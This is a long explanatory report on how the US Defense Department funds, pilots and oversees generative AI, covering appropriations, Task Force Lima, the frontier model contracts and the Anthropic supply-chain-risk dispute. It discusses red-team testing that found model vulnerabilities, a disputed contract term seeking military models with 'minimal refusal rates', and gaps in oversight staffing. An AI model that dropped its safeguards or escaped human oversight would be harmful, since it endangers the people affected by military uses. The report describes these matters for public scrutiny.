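# How Pentagon generative AI is funded and overseen: the House Defense Appropriations Subcommittee, Task Force Lima and the frontier model contracts

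## Who pays for and supervises the Pentagon's generative AI work

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the United States Department of Defense's central office for testing and buying it. Since 2023 the CDAO has run a study group on the technology (Task Force Lima) and a pilot programme (the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell), and it has signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Congress pays for this work through an annual defence spending bill, which begins in the House Defense Appropriations Subcommittee.

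Two name changes make the public record harder to follow. The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, under an executive order that the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) dates to 5 September. Its legal name is still the Department of Defense, and only an act of Congress can change that. In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, but almost all the contracts, bills and reports about its work use the old name.

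### The office

According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon created the CDAO in late 2021 by merging several organisations, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The office began work in 2022 and runs data and AI systems for the whole department. The best known is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines intelligence and battlefield data for commanders. The army, navy and air force have their own AI programmes and budgets, so the CDAO accounts for only part of the military's AI spending.

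At first the head of the CDAO answered directly to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official. On 14 August 2025 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, moved the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The CDAO (2025) presented the move as a way to speed up AI adoption. Feinberg gave Michael 60 days to produce a department-wide AI strategy, three months to propose changes to the CDAO's charter, and 120 days to produce a plan for Maven and for Advana, the office's main data platform (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* describes how the Defense Innovation Unit was also aligned under Michael. That unit is the CDAO's partner in the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, so Michael now oversees both partners in the pilot programme.

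The latest renaming followed a September 2026 executive order requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Pentagon announced the office's new name on 13 November and said that existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Cameron Stanley leads the office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) notes that the new term marks no technical milestone and changes no existing rule. More importantly for outside supervision, Vincent found that the redesigned website names only Stanley and the principal deputy, whereas earlier versions also named other officials, and that spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven.

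Supervision inside the department also looks thin. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office charged since 2022 with overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026 (reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

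### The subcommittee and its neighbours

The House Defense Appropriations Subcommittee drafts the bill that funds most of what the military does. Other bills cover military construction, family housing and nuclear warheads. Ken Calvert, a California Republican, chairs the subcommittee. Betty McCollum, a Minnesota Democrat, is the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

Calvert and McCollum both won re-election in November 2026. Calvert defeated a fellow Republican incumbent, Young Kim, in a California district, according to ABC News' *Republican Ken Calvert wins reelection to U.S. House* (2026), and CBS News (2026) projected McCollum's win in Minnesota. But Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats in the new Congress, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026), and the majority party chairs every subcommittee.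 Calvert will therefore remain chair only until the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. McCollum, who chaired the subcommittee in 2021 and 2022, would normally be next in line, but the new majority has yet to assign the posts.

The House Armed Services Committee, which the Democrat Adam Smith will chair from January, writes the annual defence policy act, the NDAA. The act sets rules and recommends funding levels. This is called authorisation, and it does not provide any money. If the policy act authorises $100 million for a programme and the spending act appropriates $60 million, the Pentagon has $60 million to spend on it.

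A proposal from June 2026 shows the division of labour between the policy committees and the appropriators. Representative Pat Harrigan offered an amendment to the policy bill that would have the CDAO prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed human experts across many fields. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) covers new duties, staff qualifications and annual reports in seventeen pages but provides no money. Even if Congress had adopted all of it, the office would still have needed the appropriators to fund the work. Some of the reports would go only to the House and Senate Armed Services committees, and others to the "congressional defense committees", a legal term that includes the appropriators.

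### One dollar, from request to contract

The CDAO has no appropriation account of its own. Its research money comes mainly from an account called Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-Wide, and its running costs are paid mainly from Operation and Maintenance, Defense-Wide. Both accounts also fund many other agencies. Research money for a new chatbot pilot in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, would first appear in the president's budget request, in a table called the R-1 that lists the department's research programmes line by line.

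To get a total for the CDAO, one has to add up its separate lines in the budget books, because the department-wide figures don't show the office's share. The fiscal 2027 request for the whole department was $1.1 trillion in discretionary money, which the annual spending bills provide, and $350 billion in mandatory money, which comes through separate legislation, according to a Congressional Research Service summary on Policy Soup's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026).

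The subcommittee can hold hearings and question officials while the budget request is pending. It held six oversight hearings and seven classified sessions between February and June 2025, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* (2025). In the same document, the committee complained that it could not check current spending data against a complete request because the administration had sent neither a full budget proposal nor detailed justifications. Such gaps make it hard to scrutinise a young programme line by line.

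The subcommittee has its greatest power when it drafts the bill. It can cut the CDAO's budget line or add to it. It can also fence money off, which means the Pentagon may not spend some share until it delivers a plan or a certification, or forbid a use outright. House rules discourage appropriators from writing new policy into a spending bill, so a prohibition usually takes the form "none of the funds may be used to...".

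Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee released their fiscal 2027 defense bill on 10 June 2026, and the defense subcommittee planned to consider it in a closed meeting the next day. The bill was $234 billion above the 2026 level, according to the committee's senior Democrat (DeLauro, 2026, *Republicans Unveil $1 Trillion+ Defense Funding Bill, Largest in History*). The full committee approved it 34 to 27 on 24 June (Ripon Advance, 2026, *House appropriators pass Calvert's FY 2027 defense spending bill*).

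The committee publishes a report with the bill. The report explains each change in tables and lists what else the committee wants from the Pentagon, such as a briefing within 90 days or a written account of how an office chooses its vendors. This report language is not law, except that recent spending acts have given legal force to the tables where Congress adds money above the request. Agencies normally follow the rest anyway, because the same members will write next year's bill. The table of contents of the fiscal 2026 report has no heading for the CDAO, so any instruction to the office must be in the funding tables or under another subject.

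The Senate writes its own version of the bill, and negotiators from the two chambers settle on one text and a joint explanatory statement. An instruction in the House report usually still applies unless the joint statement overrides it. Negotiators can drop the subcommittee's cuts or restrictions on funds at this stage, so a House bill alone is weak evidence of what the Pentagon will have to do.

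Congress had still not settled full-year defence funding for fiscal 2027 by 3 December 2026, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Three of the four House and Senate committees that mark up the defence budget had finished by August, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026). Congress then passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap that runs to 11 December, as Heckman (2026) reported in *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill* when the House approved it. The budget analyst Todd Harrison expects another stopgap into 2027, he told Demarest and Novelly (2026) in *Key Pentagon priorities in peril after Democratic sweep*. Under a stopgap the Pentagon spends at roughly last year's rate and generally may not start new programmes, so an existing chatbot pilot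 can continue but a new one generally has to wait.

Once the president signs a full-year appropriations act, the White House budget office releases the money in portions and the Pentagon's comptroller passes the CDAO its share. The money becomes an obligation when a contracting official signs a document that legally commits the government to pay it. Research money is available for new obligations for two years, and operation and maintenance money for one.

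The Pentagon can still move money after the spending act becomes law, within limits. Moving it between programmes in the same account is called reprogramming, and moving it between accounts is called a transfer. Small shifts need no permission. Larger ones, measured against a baseline that the department files after enactment, need prior approval from the defence committees, including the appropriators. Items that Congress has singled out for an increase or a cut have extra protection. The act also caps total transfers for the year and bars the department from moving money into anything that Congress has already refused to fund, which makes cuts harder to reverse.

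All these powers apply only to the annual bill. The House Appropriations Committee said in its fiscal 2026 report that the mandatory money in that year's budget plan was outside its jurisdiction. Mandatory defence money has been moving through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Demarest and Novelly judged that route unlikely to succeed for the rest of 2026 and unavailable to Republicans after that. More of the Pentagon's new money will then have to go through the appropriations subcommittees.

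### Other transaction agreements, and why a ceiling is not spending

The last step is a contract, though often not a standard one. For prototypes, the Pentagon can use an other transaction agreement, which falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's procurement rulebook. These agreements suit a technology that changes every few months because the two sides can negotiate terms from scratch, sign quickly and revise the work as they learn. Companies with no experience of government accounting rules can also take part. If a competitively awarded prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may award a production contract without a new competition. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to make such agreements a default for software.

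Other transaction agreements require less disclosure than standard contracts. As a rule, the company does not have to give the government certified cost data, and the agency does not have to publish the written justification required for a standard contract awarded without full competition. Federal law also shields the company's proposal from freedom-of-information requests for five years. The Pentagon enters the dates and amounts of awards in a public database, but outsiders mostly cannot see the terms. The government seldom publishes standard contracts in full either, though they are built largely from stock clauses that anyone can look up. An other transaction agreement may have no stock text to consult, so outsiders may be unable to find out which uses of a company's model it permits.

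Critics think the form has spread too far. One op-ed, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), traced it to a 1958 authority for NASA and called it the predominant approach to military contracting. That looks overstated in dollar terms, since standard contracts made up the great majority of Pentagon contract spending as recently as 2024. The complaint about risk to taxpayers does not depend on that claim.

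A ceiling is the most the government may ever pay under an agreement. If the Pentagon signs an agreement with a $200 million ceiling and obligates $5 million on the first day, the company can count on only the $5 million. The other $195 million would pay for later orders, which may never come, and Congress need not have appropriated it yet. The four AI companies' ceilings total $800 million, but that is not the amount the Pentagon has spent or Congress has provided. Only the obligations added to the contract records over time show how much the government has committed.

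### Timeline

- **August 2023:** The Pentagon sets up Task Force Lima.
- **2 November 2023:** The Pentagon releases a data and AI strategy, the subject of Demarest's *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden's executive order* (2023).
- **December 2024:** The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell takes over generative AI pilots.
- **16 June 2025:** The House Appropriations Committee files its report on the fiscal 2026 defence bill.
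- **June and July 2025:** The CDAO makes awards of up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.
- **14 August 2025:** Feinberg moves the CDAO under research and engineering.
- **5 September 2025:** President Trump makes "Department of War" a secondary name.
- **December 2025:** The Pentagon opens GenAI.mil, its department-wide portal to commercial models.
- **Early 2026:** The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on the use of its models.
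- **24 June 2026:** The House Appropriations Committee approves the fiscal 2027 defence bill.
- **1 September 2026:** The House passes a stopgap that runs to 11 December.
- **September 2026:** Trump orders agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win both chambers of Congress.
- **13 November 2026:** The CDAO becomes the Super Intelligence Office.
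- **3 December 2026:** Senate Majority Leader John Thune starts moving a shell bill to carry a year-end funding deal.

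## What the Pentagon's own reviews and pilots found

The Pentagon's first department-wide study of generative AI began on 10 August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, created Task Force Lima. Her main concern was large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text using patterns learned from huge amounts of writing. In her memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Hicks told the group to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" uses of the technology across the department. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) ran the task force, with help from the Pentagon offices for policy, research, acquisition, intelligence and information systems. The task force could issue guidance and recommendations, but other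 bodies made policy decisions.

Hicks set five objectives:

- speed up promising projects and joint solutions;
- bring scattered research and development efforts into one community of practice;
- evaluate solutions across doctrine, organisation, training, equipment, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy;
- educate staff and build a culture of responsible use;
- coordinate the department's dealings with other agencies, foreign partners, universities, civil society and companies.

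None of these includes a number or a test of success. The task force's charter and governance plan may have included some, but they were attachments to the memo, which is marked unclassified only when separated from them.

### Collecting uses and looking for blind spots

Navy Captain Manuel Xavier Lugo led the task force, which began by asking people across the department what they wanted the technology for. By early 2024 it had more than 180 proposed uses, according to Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'*. CSIAC, a Pentagon-sponsored information centre for cybersecurity, reported that William Streilein, the CDAO's chief technology officer, put the figure at nearly 200. Lugo estimated that in about 60% of cases people only wanted a chatbot.

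Lugo's example of a blind spot was a model that summarises a day's email but leaves out the message ordering the reader to a meeting with the boss. Someone who reads only the summary can't notice the omission, and checking for it means reading all the emails, which cancels the time saved. Lugo also expected much of the technology to run in the background without people knowing it was there, and omissions would be even harder to catch in that case.

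The department's red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, also tested models while Task Force Lima was active, according to The Washington Times (2024). At a symposium that February, Lugo avoided questions about whether language models could control autonomous weapons.

By the end, the task force had sorted the proposals into 15 areas, eight for warfighting and seven for running the department. The list is good evidence of what staff wanted from generative AI, but not evidence that the models could do the work.

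### A late report and a three-page summary

A senior official said the task force's report was in its "final stages" in July 2024 and due in August (DiNardo, 2024, *Task Force Lima report on generative AI nears 'final stages'*). No public version appeared in August. In October, DefenseScoop's *Questions on DOD's plans for generative AI swirl* (2024) described two months of unmet interview requests and no direct answers about the report's status. A spokesperson said the CDAO was checking the findings against a national security memorandum on AI that President Biden had just signed.

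On 11 December 2024 the department released the CDAO's three-page *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*. The full report is not public. The summary cites Biden's October memorandum, so the public text was written or revised well after the original deadline. Its four findings do not correspond exactly to the three headings that group its recommendations, but the recommendations address every finding.

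The task force found possible uses for generative AI in both military operations and office work, and concluded that only experiments would show which ones were worth pursuing. Units running pilots were already having trouble expanding them. It recommended that the Pentagon keep piloting quickly and remove some of the obstacles by giving the teams computing power and access to companies' experts, provisionally approving language model services on the main commercial clouds, making sure it can license frontier models, and putting testers inside each pilot team.

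The task force also found that generative AI models hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false statements. Nobody can fully explain why a model gives a particular answer, the systems have security weaknesses, and methods for testing them are immature. The task force wanted leaders to use generative AI only where it suits the job, and wanted users to understand its limits before relying on it where safety or security is at stake. It proposed plain-language guidance for users and close work with industry and universities, with the Pentagon's own research confined to military needs that commercial products do not meet. Limiting research this way is a sensible use of money, but it leaves the department relying on its suppliers to fix faults that it says it has limited means of measuring.

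Shortages of people and computing power also held pilots back. Many projects depended on individual leaders with deep technical knowledge, and even the most advanced projects lacked computing capacity. The task force recommended raising AI literacy across the force, buying more computing capacity, and telling cloud companies how much classified computing the department expected to need.

Finally, the Pentagon's rules did not suit language models. Its buying procedures are designed for hardware, which changes slowly once accepted, whereas a language model may change every few months and needs testing each time. Software also needs an "authority to operate", an official's formal acceptance of the security risk, before it may run on a military network. The task force proposed a purchasing strategy that would cover a model's whole life. It also proposed authorisations that every part of the department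 would accept, so that a tool approved in one part would not need approval again in another.

These findings are all plausible, and they are more credible because some are unflattering to the department. But outsiders can learn from the summary only which problems the task force considered important, not how large they were, because it contains no measurements. It gives no error rate for any model, no count of the pilots that ran short of computing power, and no estimate of what the missing capacity would cost.

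### Why the task force recommended its own closure

The department expected Lima to last 12 to 18 months, and Lugo said early on that its mission would not be complete until there was a plan for who would take over each part of its work. The summary partly serves as that plan. It proposes ending Lima "as an independent unit" and dividing eight continuing jobs, from security standards to purchasing strategy, among permanent offices.

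The CDAO leads all eight jobs, and the other offices, such as the Defense Innovation Unit and the chief information officer, have supporting roles. In practice, then, the work moved from a temporary team inside the CDAO to the CDAO itself.

Radha Plumb, then head of the office, gave a more practical reason in DefenseScoop's *CDAO, the Pentagon's AI-accelerating office, undergoing restructuring before presidential transition*. Plumb said one key finding was that the department urgently needed to identify useful AI faster and create ways to expand it. That required a team that could run pilots, and Plumb announced such a team the day the summary came out.

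### The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

The new team, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, was part of the CDAO and reported directly to its head. It worked with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, and took in the CDAO's work on testing and responsible use. Lugo had moved to another project and did not join the team.

The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell took over Task Force Lima's 15 areas. The CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists eight for warfighting: cyber operations, information operations, intelligence, drones and other autonomous systems, weapons development and testing, logistics, operational planning, and command and control, including help with commanders' decisions. The other seven are for office management: finance, human resources, supply chains, health records, legal work, procurement, and software development and cybersecurity.

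Plumb announced a first budget of $100 million. The split in Breaking Defense (2024) agrees with the one in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*, and the parts add up to the total:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Small-business research awards | $40 million |
| Four frontier AI pilots | $35 million |
| Computing power and cloud "sandboxes" for testing | $20 million |
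| Quick experiments with users | $5 million |

The two reports rest on the same briefing, so they confirm what the Pentagon announced but don't show what it spent. The money was to come from research funds for fiscal 2024 and 2025. Because such funds have a two-year limit, the cell could not use its original budget to start anything new after September 2026.

The small-business awards had drawn about 400 applications, and Plumb expected to make the awards in mid-January 2025. Two sandboxes, closed environments where developers could try out models, were to open that month on two companies' clouds, with two more by summer. The four pilots, two for operations and two for office work, would start "immediately" and run in 90-day increments with the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations, and with other Pentagon organisations.

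Plumb gave no date for deploying any of the tools, because how reliable a tool needs to be depends on its job. A model would have to do what its users wanted without doing things they did not want.

### What the pilots have produced

The start was slower than the announcement suggested. SIGNAL Media's *Novel DoD Group Begins Prototype Production* reported that the cell was only beginning to build prototypes about half a year after the launch. Jonathan Elliott, the cell's acting director, said the team would test each tool throughout development to find out whether it raised or lowered users' performance. The team would use the results to decide where the department should adopt generative AI and how much computing to buy. Elliott would not discuss the individual uses in detail, citing classification rules.

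The department does not appear to have published any of those comparisons, which would answer most of the questions the Lima summary leaves open. According to MeriTalk, Elliott told a conference in June 2025 that staff with chatbots at their desks were seeing "massive productivity gains", but gave no figure. Nine months later GovConWire's *How DOW's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell Is Accelerating GenAI for Military Missions* (2026) repeated the remark. In July 2026 the cell's web page offered a fact sheet, a toolkit, a glossary and the Lima summary, but no pilot results.

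The closest thing to a published result comes from a separate CDAO project in military medicine. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions through a chatbot (Nextgov, *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities*, 2025). More than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three models and found over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases (Fox, *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*).

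That is useful evidence that medical staff can find faults in these systems, and it supports Task Force Lima's caution. But the total of 800 potential faults is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers the systems gave, and it doesn't distinguish a clumsy phrase from a wrong dose.

The CDAO also had one tool in use by the end of 2024. Plumb said the office had bought a language-model translation tool for two military services that had planned to budget for it a few years later. This shows the office could speed up a purchase, but Plumb did not say how accurate the translations were.

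Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the department is caught in a "scaling trap", where impressive pilots never spread. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, he describes this as a common problem in large organisations. The Lima summary also identifies scaling as a problem, but without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether the cell's pilots stalled because of the rules or because the tools did not work well enough.

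### What became of the cell

The cell was still open in March 2026, with Elliott as its director. Its history after that is hard to trace. In June 2026, the CDAO's official history included the GenAI.mil portal and a drone project with special operations forces, but had no entry for the cell or Task Force Lima.

The cell's work may have continued under another name. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget request included a "Frontier AI" initiative to run prototypes with AI companies and combatant commands and to buy models for the whole department, according to HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*. This closely resembles the cell's work. The budget line that includes the initiative grew from $53.3 million in 2025 to a requested $582.6 million, but the larger figure also covers data labelling, autonomy and a cloud network for allied forces, so it doesn't show how much would go to generative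 AI.

The department made larger commitments before the pilots were finished. Defense Daily's *DoD AI Office Awards Frontier AI Contracts For Workflow Needs* reported the last of the $200 million-ceiling awards in July 2025, within weeks of the first prototype work, so finished pilots can hardly have guided the choice of companies. The awards may even have paid for some of the prototypes, since Elliott had said a contract would cover building them. The CDAO's head, Cameron Stanley, said "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes" when the office took its new name in November 2026.

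### NIPRGPT and CamoGPT

While Task Force Lima was still working, two of the services built their own chatbots. The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network, in June 2024. The laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* called it an "experimental bridge" while the service continued to study commercial products. The Army's AI Integration Center began prototyping CamoGPT the same year, adding Army doctrine and training material.

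The Lima summary recommended expanding both because employees without an approved chatbot might paste sensitive material into a public one. This fit poorly with the advice to rely on commercial products, and the department later mostly chose the commercial ones.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reports that more than 80,000 Air Force and Space Force personnel tried NIPRGPT within three months, and that 700,000 people across the department eventually used it. It ran on customised versions of public models, reportedly including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, though the Air Force never disclosed which. Some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting money on something they already sold. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks over cybersecurity and data concerns. A few months earlier, Lima had described this problem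 of one service not accepting another's approval.

The Air Force had planned to retire its NIPRGPT chatbot in 2026. After GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025, the Air Force moved the date up to 31 December and gave users three weeks to switch, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reported. Users would lose their chat histories, and the Air Force had supplied no export tool. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* later confirmed the shutdown. An Air Force spokesperson said usage data from NIPRGPT had informed the department's strategy. The public figures count everyone who used the chatbot, whether once or every day.

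The Army kept CamoGPT in a smaller role. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence*, a team of three soldiers and five contractors had been trying to make it a program of record, a permanent program with its own place in the budget. Instead, the Army moved it back to research, where it is used to test AI agents, software that carries out tasks in several steps. In DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026), the Army said CamoGPT had spread only because there was no service-wide alternative. Soldiers now have two, GenAI.mil and an Army workspace with more than 23 commercial models.

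### Few outside checks

Nearly all public information about Task Force Lima and the cell comes from the Defense Department itself, and the bodies that might check its work have examined other subjects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied generative AI at 12 federal agencies, including the Defense Department. It reviewed the lists of AI uses that the other 11 had filed, but the Defense Department is exempt from filing one.

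In November 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general issued an evaluation whose title covered the CDAO's governance and acquisition of AI. The inspector general found governance gaps serious enough to need action, then limited the review to strategy and policy and said it would consider examining the office's AI products later. In June 2026, the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a new project to determine which recommendations from that evaluation and four other reports remain open. The project's stated aim does not include testing whether the chatbots and pilots worked.

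## What the contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI show

The Pentagon signed the first of its four frontier AI agreements in June 2025, with OpenAI. On 14 July the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI and listed OpenAI's earlier award with them, which may be why some accounts date all four to July. All four are prototype agreements, each with a ceiling of $200 million.

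According to its contract notice for OpenAI, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 of fiscal 2025 research money at signing, or 1% of the contract's ceiling. The July announcement gave only ceilings for the other three companies. Later amendments added work to the agreements, so the obligations have presumably grown, but the ceilings don't show by how much.

The ceilings also leave out other ways the Pentagon gets these companies' models. In July 2025 the CDAO was already offering commercial models through an Army workspace and its own Advana and Maven platforms. The department had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A commander may therefore use Claude under a contract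 between the Pentagon and another company.

### More than 400 pages

In March 2026, neither OpenAI nor the government would release the text of their newest agreement (The Intercept, 2026). The news site sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages on the four companies' contracts. It described them that September in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

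The documents are the 2025 agreements and later amendments, many heavily redacted. The government blacked out descriptions of the work the amendments added, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The only agreement for classified networks in the set is OpenAI's, because the government had not yet handed over the others.

The readable parts of the contracts cover much more than software sales. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting" and to exchange information with the Pentagon. The department may give them test datasets, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, they report on how their models perform, predict where the technology is going and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Staff from all four companies take part in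 tabletop exercises, in which participants talk or play through an imagined crisis.

Much of this is sensible, since the department can hardly plan for models it knows nothing about. But it also means the companies advise the Pentagon on a strategy that will determine how much it buys from them.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects most to the terms that require the companies to predict what dangers their next models might bring. The reason given in the contracts is that the companies have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can help the Pentagon avoid being surprised. Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. Khlaaf thinks their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race, and wants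 independent assessments instead.

Both points can be right. Only the labs have seen their unreleased models, so the Pentagon would lose information by ignoring the labs. But its office for responsible AI is understaffed and may be unable to check what the labs say.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, sees a contradiction between the companies' public "red lines" on autonomous weapons and contracts that mention work on "autonomous systems". The phrase is too broad to prove a contradiction, because it could cover a supply drone as well as a weapon that picks its own targets, and the redactions hide which the Pentagon meant.

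OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 goes further than the original agreements by placing OpenAI engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, to help staff install and use its models. The government completely redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but their classified-network agreements are missing and could contain one.

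### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, which can hinder lawful military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, will not help rank targets for drone strikes.

One of the released documents, amendment P00003 to OpenAI's agreement, provides for "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). In a separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003. OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the signed version included the phrase "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in a draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it.

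The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that this document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one without giving a firm date. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, offered a full account of how the mistake had happened and then stopped replying.

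OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since agencies sometimes release the wrong file, but neither side has produced the signed text, which would settle the matter. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. Its spokesperson said the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if a superseded version had contained it. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything under it.

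The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't neutral, but OpenAI agrees that the Pentagon asked for the wording. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. It could also mean a model that helps with lawful targeting but refuses to help build a biological weapon. The document does not list the requests the Pentagon wanted the model to accept.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

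A company can also limit its model through a usage policy, which is a promise by the customer not to use the model in certain ways. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy was purely a contract term, and the district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

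In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

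The Pentagon's argument was mainly about who should decide. Hegseth said that a company's terms of service should not give its executives a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the CDAO, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want an operation to depend on that call. Even Khlaaf, a critic of the military contracts, worries about companies making wartime decisions that belong to governments.

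Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be catastrophic. On surveillance, Anthropic said that AI makes possible things "that existing law was not written to address". If that is right, a contract allowing any lawful use offers little protection against them, because the law doesn't cover them. The dispute is therefore largely about whether existing law is a good enough limit, which is an odd question to settle in a procurement contract.

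Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

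### The designation

Sources date the designation to either February or March 2026 because the Pentagon acted in stages. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day.

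Anthropic (2026) explained in a court filing that there were two designations, under separate laws. One used 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems to prevent sabotage by an adversary. The other used 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. Hegseth and the company could not resolve both in one court, so the dispute became two cases.

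Michael had set out the reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. But on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract language.

Before using § 3252, the Pentagon must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and notify Congress. Hegseth wrote to several congressional committees, but the letters did not describe any alternatives the department had considered.

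### Two courts, opposite rulings

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the designation and related orders | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins on most claims | 25 September: Pentagon wins, 2–1 |
| Latest known position | Government's appeal still open in October | Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October |

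Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk under § 3252, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

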